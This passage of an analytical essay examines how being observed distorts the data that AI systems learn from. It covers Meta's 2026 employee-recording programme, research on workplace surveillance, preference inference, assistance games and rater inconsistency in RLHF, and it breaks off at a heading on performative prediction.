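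The plan relied on staff working as they normally would, but Meta almost immediately gave them a reason to change their habits. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when employees worried that the tool could see their Gmail, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that it might be best not to check personal email on a work computer. Anyone who took this advice moved part of their normal computer use to another device. Bosworth also told staff that they could not opt out on a work laptop.

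Meta tried to reassure employees that the recording would not affect them. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. On 30 April the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a staff meeting that no human was watching what people did on their computers, according to a leaked recording quoted by Common Dreams (2026). An employee who believed this had no reason to change their behaviour to impress a manager. But Meta had confirmed in the week of the announcement that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". Staff could reasonably expect a model that learned their jobs to affect them, whatever happened to their performance reviews, so this was not the neutral exposure that Carpenter had in mind.

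### Protest, pauses and a leak

In May, employees circulated the *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. They argued that the tool would inevitably collect health information and other sensitive data, and objected that executives had been able to opt out. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that staff put up flyers in at least five American offices on 12 May.

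Others resisted more quietly. A pop-up prompted staff to enable the tool, and some who didn't want to sign the petition put off installing it and lived with the notifications, according to WIRED's *An Engineer’s Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going Viral Inside Meta* (2026). Some found ways to switch it off in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*.

Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites and captured emails and chat messages that colleagues abroad, who did not have the tool, sent to American staff. Meta had told those colleagues about this, so they too had a reason to write more guardedly.

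By early June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request full exemptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. A memo described the pause as a chance to "catch up on something personal" and said recording would restart automatically afterwards. Those who could apply for an exemption included staff who handled sensitive material, staff who feared bandwidth problems at home, and field staff with limited access to power. Some employees had complained that the tool used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

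Meta paused the programme on 22 June because of a security failure. It had discovered on 18 June that employees across the company could open databases of the recorded material, and its first attempt to fix this failed, according to Outlook Business. An engineer issued an internal security notice on the day of the pause. The exposed data included private conversations and "people & performance data", according to documents quoted in Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

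The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and by then more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta indicated taking part would be optional if it brought the programme back.

### Did the recording change anyone's work?

Nobody has published a comparison of how Meta's staff worked with the tool on and with it off. The protests show that many people disliked it, and the delayed installations show that some avoided it, but neither shows whether or how the rest behaved differently while being recorded.

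A comparison of employees' work before and after April would be hard to interpret because the layoffs came in May. Someone who worked longer hours that month may have been worried about their job rather than the recording. The Boston bombing complicates the Wikipedia data in a similar way.

Meta may have the records for a better test. An employee who analysed the tool's log files concluded that it was built onto existing security software, which gave it access to code changes, the web addresses people visited, and when their computers slept and woke. Meta called the conclusions of her post "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about its claims. If she was right about the security software, Meta could check whether each person's activity changed on the day the new tool arrived. Because the security software would already have been recording staff, this would measure the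 effect of adding a second observer and would not show how people behave unobserved. It would also mean analysing employees' behaviour, which Meta had promised not to do with the MCI data.

It is also unclear whether any model was trained on the recordings. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained AI models on them. Yet Zuckerberg told staff in April that Meta was using the data "to feed a very large amount of content into the AI model". He said this nine days after the announcement, so he may have been describing the plan rather than training that had already happened. In late October, Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) still found the accounts contradictory and took no position.

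### How pauses and exemptions select the data

Even if everyone at Meta worked the same way whether the tool was on or off, the recordings could give a false picture, because staff had some control over when it was on. If people paused it to pay a bill or read a medical letter, the data would contain few examples of either. The recordings might also miss ordinary work, if someone finished with the letter after five minutes and went back to their messages during the rest of the half-hour pause.

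Exemptions and refusals remove all of a person's work from the data, not just single tasks. People who handle sensitive material probably work differently from those who don't, perhaps checking more carefully who will receive a file. Field staff use their computers in different conditions from people at a desk. Employees who switched the tool off may have been more worried about privacy than their colleagues, and they are missing from the data much as shy baboons are from a nearby observer's records.

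The size of the resulting error follows from a short formula. Let x be some feature of how a person works, and r the share of that person's work that the tool records. If everyone does the same amount of work, then

average x in the recordings = true average of x + Cov(x, r) / average of r.

The covariance Cov(x, r) is positive if people with a high x are recorded more than others and negative if they are recorded less. If recording has nothing to do with x, it is zero and the recordings give the right average, however many hours are missing.

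For example, suppose that a fifth of employees are cautious and check the recipients of 80 per cent of their emails, while the others check 40 per cent. The true average is 48 per cent. If the cautious employees keep the tool off for half of their work and everyone else leaves it on, the covariance is −0.032 and the average of r is 0.9. The recordings will then show people checking about 44 per cent of their emails. Recording ten times as many employees would not correct this error if the cautious ones still kept the tool off for half of their work.

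Meta could correct the average by giving more weight to the people it recorded less. Counting each recorded email from the cautious group twice would bring the average back to 48 per cent. But Meta would need to know which group each email came from, and it told staff that it would separate the data from identifying information so that it could not look up an individual's records. This would make the correction harder unless Meta kept some label for each person's job or how often they paused recording. Weighting also cannot restore a task that people always paused recording for, because there would be no records of it to weight.

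How much the missing tasks matter depends on what the model should learn. People probably open a dropdown menu much the same way whether they are booking a meeting or claiming for medical treatment, so a model could learn how to use the menu from the tasks that remain. It would have more difficulty learning which option to choose on the medical form. The missing tasks would therefore matter most for an agent that handled people's private affairs, where a mistake could also do more harm.

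Compulsory recording avoids much of this selection. According to WIRED, other companies building such agents have usually recorded volunteers, sometimes for pay. Volunteers may differ from other people, so refusing an opt-out had a statistical advantage, although Meta lost part of it by excluding staff outside the United States. But compulsion also keeps unwilling people in the data and gives them a reason to work differently. If Meta restarts the programme with volunteers, they may behave more naturally on average, but they will be less representative of its staff.

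Zuckerberg told staff that they were more intelligent on average than the people a company could hire to do such tasks, and that models would learn to code faster from strong engineers. On that reasoning, Meta does not need recordings of typical computer users, and whether its best engineers opt out matters more than how many employees do.

### What monitoring does to work

American employers can generally monitor work devices for security, training, evaluation and safety. AI lets them do it continuously, and the same tool can both check on workers and help them. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King announced an AI chatbot for staff headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, and also alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. The best evidence for the employers' case comes from tasks with a clear right answer. Electronic badges raised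 handwashing in hospitals for years, and a hospital has good reason to want that even if its staff find the badges intrusive.

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 participants across many kinds of work and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring increased stress regardless of its type, though workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

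Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. The table gives their average correlations.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 |

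These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. The two analyses also cover much of the same research, so they are not independent confirmations.

An average near zero for performance could hide gains in some jobs and losses in others. The average also depends on what employers count as performance. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. She looked after people with chronic illnesses and often needed an interpreter. Shorter appointments would improve her figures if the clinic counted patients per day, but might make her care worse.

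Recording can change how employees work even if their performance stays the same. Two employees can finish the same report in an afternoon, one by trying things out and undoing them, the other by planning each step because the screen is being recorded. Their manager would see no difference, but the difference would affect a model trained on their clicks and keystrokes, which learns from how they worked as well as from the result.

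Monitoring can also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, for instance by taking unapproved breaks or deliberately working slowly. The survey can't show which came first, since employers may monitor people more closely where rule-breaking is already common. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees. They told half the group that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

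Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their conduct because someone else seems to have taken charge of it. Fair treatment by the employer weakened this effect. By contrast, hospital staff washed their hands more often when an auditor was near, but washing is easy and many of them presumably wanted clean hands anyway. A single experiment is also weak evidence of how people behave after months of monitoring, and the correlation of 0.09 in the table suggests that monitoring usually has a modest effect on rule-breaking.

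If Meta's programme had this effect, its models might have learned from people who were deliberately working slowly. Nobody has reported that this happened. The employees WIRED and heise online describe resisted by keeping the tool off, which leaves gaps in the data but does not add misleading examples.

### Resistance to an algorithm

Zuckerberg's assurance that no human was watching is reassuring only if people mind being watched by a machine less than by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first, 107 people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. Those who recalled an algorithm felt they had had less autonomy and reported a stronger intention to resist.

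Two further experiments, with 157 and 117 people, measured actual work. Participants thought up ideas while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them, and partway through they were told that they were not producing enough. In both experiments, people under AI surveillance came up with fewer ideas. They also criticised the surveillance more often. In one experiment, over 30 per cent of them did so, compared with about 7 per cent of those monitored by a human.

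People in these two studies may have reacted to the machine's message telling them to try harder, and might have worked normally if it had only watched. Meta's tool gave its staff no such feedback, so the results are hard to apply to it. Counting ideas also measures effort better than quality, and a machine judge can affect the two differently, as it did when people wrote captions for ChatGPT to judge.

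In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Algorithmic surveillance again reduced their sense of autonomy and increased their intention to resist, but the effects were smaller when the surveillance was meant to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. An employer could take this as a reason to present monitoring as coaching, though real employees may be harder to reassure than people imagining a job.

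Meta said the recordings were meant to improve a model, not to evaluate staff, and it wasn't offering to develop their skills. The experiments don't show how people respond to being recorded for that purpose. The leak undermined the assurance that only a machine would see the recordings. Employees asked to volunteer for a new version will have to consider both what a model might learn from their work and which colleagues might one day be able to read it.

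## Inferring preferences from people who know they are observed

Anyone who trains a model on recordings like Meta's has to separate what people want from how they respond to the recording. This is easiest if observation changes only what people do and leaves their preferences alone, so assume for now that it does. The noisy-rational formula can then allow for the observer with one extra term:

value of an act = private value + o × observer value.

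Here o is 1 when the person believes someone or something is observing them, and 0 otherwise. The observer value, which can be negative, is whatever the act gains or loses because of the observer, such as a manager's approval, the risk of a police visit, or a useful lesson for an AI.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A responder in the ultimatum game can accept $2 from a $10 pot or reject it and get nothing. Accepting is worth $2 minus the responder's dislike of unfair treatment, measured in dollars. The learner is given the correct value of b, which is 1. The responder accepts 62 per cent of many such offers when unobserved and 50 per cent when an AI will learn from the choice.

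With only two options, the noisy-rational formula becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (value of accepting − value of rejecting),

where p is the probability of accepting. Statisticians call the left-hand side the log-odds. It is zero when p is 50 per cent and positive when p is higher.

| Condition | Acceptance | Log-odds | Dislike of unfairness if the learner ignores the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 62% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
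| Observed | 50% | 0 | $2.00 |

A learner that uses only the observed choices will estimate the dislike at $2.00, when it is really $1.51. Its predictions will be accurate as long as the observation continues. But suppose it later handles offers for the responder in private and receives one of $1.75. If the responder dislikes this offer as much as the $2 one, they would accept it 56 per cent of the time. The learner predicts that they would accept it only 44 per cent of the time, so it turns the offer down. It would make the same mistake with any offer between $1.51 and $2.00.

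A learner with both sets of choices can subtract one log-odds from the other to find that observation lowers the value of accepting by 49 cents. If the responder is always observed, the learner can't tell how much of the $2.00 comes from dislike and how much from observation. A dislike of $1.51 and an observer value of −$0.49 fit the choices, but so do $1.00 and −$1.00, or $2.50 and +$0.50. More observed choices would make the learner more certain that the acceptance rate is 50 per cent, but wouldn't separate the two values.

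Even with both conditions, measuring the difference takes many choices. With 100 offers in each condition, a 95% interval for the observer value would run from about −$1.05 to +$0.07, so there might be no effect. With 400 in each, it would run from −$0.77 to −$0.21.

The example also assumes that observation leaves b at 1. If an observer made the responder so nervous that they chose at random, they would accept 50 per cent of offers regardless of their preferences. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing offers of several sizes. A fixed observer value lowers the log-odds of acceptance by the same amount at every offer size, whereas a smaller b brings every acceptance rate closer to 50 per cent.

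The observer value may not be fixed, either. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses a more general model, in which an agent's reward depends on what the observer believes about it. A responder in that model might reject the first few low offers to teach the AI that they refuse such offers, then accept the rest once they thought it had learned this. Averaging over the whole session would hide this change.

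### Why more of the same data does not help

Comparisons between chatbot answers have the same problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice between two answers as

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value.

The default is a bias towards one answer for reasons other than its value, such as because it came first or is in a familiar format. Attention is how much of the real difference between the answers the rater notices, so it corresponds to b. A near-even split can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better but few raters notice.

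The observer term can naturally be treated as part of the default. Xing proves that any proposed values fit the recorded choices exactly under some set of defaults. Without further assumptions, the same choices are therefore compatible with opposite preferences.

Distorted choices may be inconsistent with one another. If each answer has a single value, the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, and Xing tests whether they do. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, 4.2 per cent of the pattern in the log-odds broke this rule, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. The excess may be a sign of uneven attention, but pooling different questions and voters could also produce it.

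Choices can pass a consistency check even when being observed has changed them. Suppose someone privately values three answers at 2, 1 and 0, but when observed adds 3 to the third because it looks respectable. Their choices will then perfectly fit values of 2, 1 and 3, so a system learning from them will infer consistent preferences that rank the person's least favourite answer first.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of the argument. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but require different actions, any method that relies on the records alone will choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of them. An experiment or a reliable statement from the person can distinguish the two worlds.

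But the experiment has to change the right thing. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who repeatedly chose among options with unknown success rates. A user who misperceives results at a fixed rate acts exactly like an accurate user facing different odds. Three methods of telling these users apart did no better than guessing when given up to 800 choices.

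Biechy and colleagues were able to detect a different bias, in which users discount bad news about an option they already favour. They made that option fail repeatedly. Accurate users gave up on it while biased users kept choosing it, and 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell most of them apart. But this test cannot identify users who overlook some successes at a fixed rate, because they see the forced failures as clearly as anyone else. Detecting an observer effect requires an experiment that changes the observation itself.

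A common suggestion is to collect data in more settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the ways to narrow down a learned reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward learned in environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences will work in new ones. These results apply to environments that share one reward. If people know they are being recorded in every environment, the observer value will be part of that reward, and the learner will apply it even where nobody is watching.

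### Assistance games

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them can also help it, by choosing acts that are easy to learn from. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. At each step both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.

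If a robot simply copied people's goals, watching someone have coffee every morning could teach it to seek coffee for itself. With the shared reward, it learns to fetch coffee for the person instead. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

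Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use office supplies to illustrate the conflict between expert behaviour and good teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later.

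The same calculation for other values of θ shows that the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. The human in this example pretends to be indifferent, yet the robot gets a better estimate, 0.5 instead of 0.25. Being observed can therefore make a person's behaviour more informative, provided the person and the machine have the same objective.

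Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from a demonstrated route across a grid and then acted alone. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited other good spots. Over 500 random sets of goals, the robot did better on every measure after the teaching demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot's model of the demonstrator allowed for some mistakes. If the model assumed random moves, the robot learned nothing, and if it assumed perfect ones, many different goals predicted the same route.

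The demonstrators in that simulation were programs, but people also teach this way. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to move to one of three goals on a grid. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one if a partner who saw their moves could work out where the goal was. When they could choose between an ambiguous route and one that made the goal clearer, people showing a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

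In a second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty. People who were teaching a partner wandered across all the safe colours, and some went back and forth between them only to show that they were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the rewards better from these routes, even though it treated them as ordinary behaviour.

Later work has made assistance games more practical to solve. Earlier studies mostly used about ten or fewer possible reward settings, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a building game modelled on Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for a human and an assistant to both learn good strategies over repeated play. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions when a single step can settle what the human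 wants. A machine using these methods still needs an accurate idea of how the person behaves, especially whether they are teaching.

### Taking teachers literally

A designer who doesn't know whether people are teaching the AI has to choose which wrong assumption to risk. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal learner, which assumes people simply do what is best for them, with a pedagogic learner, which assumes they are teaching.

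In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is behaving ordinarily, should put the probability that the grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, should be certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have used it if they could. If the person was just walking to work, the pedagogic robot may be wrong, but because it is certain, it has no reason to ask.

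Milli and Dragan prove that taking a teacher literally never does worse than treating an ordinary person as a teacher. Write U(person, learner) for how well a pair does. Then

U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pedagogic).

The outer two inequalities hold because each learner is the best possible one for the kind of person it is designed to learn from. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, helps a literal learner at least as much as ordinary behaviour does.

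They then tested the learners on the routes from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did worse with ordinary people than the literal learner did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that people asked to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model fitted 90 per cent of the people who were not asked to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner was still more accurate than the literal learner in those simulations, so real teachers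 must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

Giving the pedagogic learner a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen using an invented dataset of nine acts by people with one of two goals. One model predicts the acts four times as well as another, but assigns a lower probability to the correct goals, 0.125 compared with 0.148. (The paper misprints the second figure, but its conclusion holds.) The worse predictor badly underestimates how often people with one goal perform a certain act, but this doesn't harm its inference of goals, because nobody with the other goal performs that act. A company that adds an observer term to its model therefore can't judge the result only by how well it predicts behaviour.

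The proof favours simple learners only when the person and the machine share a goal. A job applicant who exaggerates their analytical side for an AI isn't trying to help it choose the best candidate. Several people teaching one machine may also have different aims. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves a whole group, where some members may gain by misleading it about what they want. The paper examines how far having to act against their own preferences reduces this temptation. In the ultimatum experiments, doing so meant giving up only a few cents, and a false "like" takes almost no effort.

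The proof also does not show that ignoring an observer effect is safer than correcting for it. In the worked example, a learner overestimates the dislike of unfairness by 49 cents if it ignores a real effect of that size, and underestimates it by the same amount if it subtracts 49 cents when the observer made no difference.

### Raters always have an observer

Raters who compare chatbot answers are always observed, because their task exists only so that a system can learn from their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that because most raters are paid workers in managed systems, their working conditions may shift many of their judgments in the same direction. If so, averaging over more raters would not remove the error. The paper presents this as a plausible hypothesis that companies could test.

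In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters always have a preference to report. In one dataset, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

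Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The removed raters had given harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, but they weren't necessarily worse judges. A rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select severe raters instead of thoughtful ones.

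Ordinary inconsistency also makes observer effects harder to measure. If a person's score for the same greeting can move by 90 points with nothing else changed, a difference between one observed and one unobserved rating is very weak evidence of an observer effect. Researchers would need repeated ratings in both conditions to distinguish an effect from ordinary variation.

People may not remember which answer they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. In 200 cases, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

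The result does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page never displayed both answers together, and someone can choose for a good reason and forget it a minute later. Some participants who did not report the swap at the time described it in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it and kept quiet, perhaps because they were being paid and did not want to seem difficult, which would be an observer effect.

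### Whether private behaviour is better evidence

In the worked example, $1.51 counted as the right answer because the aim was to learn what the responder does in private. Someone who wants to know how the responder would like people to be treated might prefer $2.00. The choice between the two figures depends on why being observed changes the responder's behaviour.

The argument for inferring preferences from private behaviour is that an audience gives people motives unrelated to the act itself. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) model a government or charity that decides how visible people's good deeds should be and also wants to learn from those deeds what people value. In their model, visibility increases contributions but makes them a poorer guide to whether people think the cause is worthwhile. For example, a town that publishes the names of donors to a new park may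 raise more money but learn less about whether residents want the park.

In Ali and Bénabou's model, uncertainty about how much people care about their image makes their preferences harder to infer. If everyone gave exactly $10 more when their name was published, the town could subtract $10 to find what they would have given privately. It can't do that if concern for image varies between people and from year to year in ways it doesn't know. Greater visibility magnifies the effect of those variations, so the town learns less about people's preferences.

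Public behaviour is especially weak evidence of what people value when they fear disgrace, and laws based on it lag behind changes in those values. Ali and Bénabou cite the change in attitudes to homosexuality, which many American states once condemned as immoral. An AI trained on public behaviour under such stigma would learn the stigma as though it were a preference, and might then help to enforce it.

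One argument for inferring preferences from observed behaviour is that people often fall short of their own standards in private. Nurses who clean their hands half the time when nobody is near do not want half their patients exposed to infection. An auditor's presence brings their conduct closer to a rule that most of them presumably accept. Being watched also discourages people from lying and leaving work to others, habits that few would ask an assistant to copy on their behalf.

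An observer may also make people pay more attention. In Xing's model, when attention is low, doubling it means that only about a quarter as many choices are needed to find out which option a person prefers. A rater who knows that someone will check their work may therefore give better evidence than one who clicks through the task alone, even if the first rater also tries to look good.

An observer can make people more honest or more afraid, so neither side is right in general. The nurse who washes their hands more and the reader who avoids a Wikipedia article on dirty bombs are both responding to surveillance. But the nurse would probably defend the extra handwashing, while the reader would probably still like to read the article.

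Some behaviour suggests which kind of case it is. People who pay a trainer to watch them exercise, or who study in a library because they waste time at home, have chosen to be observed and presumably want the effect. Avoiding observation is weaker evidence, since someone may turn off a camera just for privacy. Varying the audience also helps. Applicants who describe themselves as analytical to an AI and intuitive to a person can't be revealing their deepest values to both. A change that is the same in front of every audience could reflect either a value the person holds or a norm that all the audiences share.

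Which behaviour a model should learn from also depends on what the model is for. A system that orders someone's lunch could reasonably start from what they eat when they are alone. A system that drafts rules for sharing money among strangers might do better to learn from people who turned down low offers because they knew an AI would learn from their choices.

### Remedies

The worked example suggests that the most direct remedy is to collect choices both with and without observation. People should be assigned to the two conditions at random. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a hidden trait can mislead a system learning preferences if it affects both the data people supply and their preferences, as when experts ask different questions from beginners and prefer different answers. Comparing people who volunteer to be recorded with those who refuse would have the same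 problem.

A study that compares the same people with and without observation should also begin with the unobserved condition, because participants in the ultimatum experiments still behaved differently after they stopped training the AI.

An average correction can still be wrong for individuals. Suppose half the responders don't react to an observer, and the other half value accepting 98 cents less when observed. The average effect is 49 cents, and subtracting it would make the estimate wrong by 49 cents for every responder. A system that serves individuals would need each person's choices with and without an observer, and the interval calculated above suggests how many choices it would need.

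A harder problem is that learning from unobserved choices requires somebody to record them. One way round this is to collect answers that reveal little about any individual, as in the Zurich coin-toss experiments. A survey could ask people to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 70 per cent say "yes", the truthful answer is "yes" for about 40 per cent, by the formula from those experiments, 2p − 1, where p is the share who say "yes". Each person has less reason to pretend because a "yes" may only mean that the coin landed heads. However, the method gives results only for groups and needs more people than a direct question.

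Covert recording would come closest to setting o to zero. But it takes away people's chance to refuse, and the acts they hide are often those they least want recorded. It also works only until they find out, for instance through a leak like Snowden's. If a company were caught recording in secret, its users could hold back even when they use services that record nothing, which would make honest measurements harder for everyone.

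A company could record people secretly and ask for permission afterwards, which would be fairer than never asking if it deleted the data of anyone who refused. But deleting that data would make the rest unrepresentative. People can also agree beforehand to be recorded at times they aren't told. They would then behave as people do when someone might be watching, which may differ from how they behave in private.

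Biechy and colleagues face a similar difficulty with their own method. Even 16 forced failures in a row would frustrate real users and damage their trust, and those users may have been right to favour the option the researchers made fail. They argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice. Tests should use people who have agreed to take part, with low stakes and counter-evidence that participants can verify.

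An alternative to inferring preferences from behaviour is to ask people what they want. Economists have studied how to reward answers so that people do best by being honest. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) considers a company that wants to know which products a customer finds acceptable, without asking for a full ranking. Under some natural requirements, only two requests allow such a reward: asking for the customer's favourite, if any product is acceptable, or asking for the complete set of acceptable products.

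However, people also know they are observed when they answer questions. If looking generous is worth 49 cents to someone, paying them 20 cents more for the truth than for a lie won't get the truth from them. Questions can also create opinions that people did not have before. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks such as repeating a question later or rewording it, and Wu suggests recording how confident people are or having them state their criteria before they choose. These checks can expose unstable answers, but a person who gives the same false, flattering answer every time will pass them.

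Direct questions are most useful for finding out which of two behaviours a person wants a system to follow, because behaviour alone can't settle that. A shopping assistant could tell its user that they buy fruit when their family can see the order and pastries otherwise, then ask what to put in next week's basket. The user might still give the respectable answer, but they would be aware of both habits when answering, and could change the instruction after trying it for a week.

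## Systems that change the people they learn from

A shopping assistant that fills someone's basket every week may change their tastes while learning them. Adding a separate observer term to the value of each act can't correct for this, because it assumes the person's own preferences stay fixed. Once a system uses what it has learned to recommend things, set prices or give advice, people react, and their reactions become part of the data for its next version.

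### Forecasts that people react to

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, described a similar problem in 1928. He argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. Election polls can likewise change the votes they are used to predict. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) distinguishes a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leading party, from an underdog effect, in which they move towards a party that is behind.

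Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year showed that a published forecast can come true even if people react to it, provided the forecaster allows for their reaction before publishing.

Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like an underdog, so she loses one point for every four points by which a forecast puts her above 50 per cent. If f is the published forecast, her share of the vote will be

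60 − (f − 50) / 4.

If a forecaster publishes 60, the forecast will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 57.5. But a forecast of 58 will be right, because publishing it lowers her share by two points, from 60 to 58. Mathematicians call 58 a fixed point, because the result matches the forecast even after people react to it.

The proof that a fixed point exists requires the reaction to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains Simon's argument with a pencil and a square. Forecasts from 0 to 100 run along the bottom of the square and results from 0 to 100 run up the side, so the diagonal from bottom left to top right marks every forecast that comes true. The line showing how results depend on forecasts starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right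 edge, on or below it. If the line is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

If the reaction does jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate gets 45 per cent whenever a forecast puts her at 50 or more, and 55 per cent whenever it puts her lower. Any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong. Votes come in whole numbers, so no real reaction is perfectly continuous, but when millions of voters react at different points, the steps are usually too small to matter.

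There may also be several correct forecasts. If voters flock to whoever is ahead, a forecast of 40 might produce 40 and a forecast of 60 might produce 60. The forecaster could then choose the winner and still be correct. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even when nobody could have predicted the outcome correctly in private.

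The 1954 results show that a correct forecast exists, but finding it is harder. As Palacio-Vera points out, forecasters would need to know how people will react, including how many will believe them. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a more general model of markets, a correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow range of data.

### Retraining until the errors disappear

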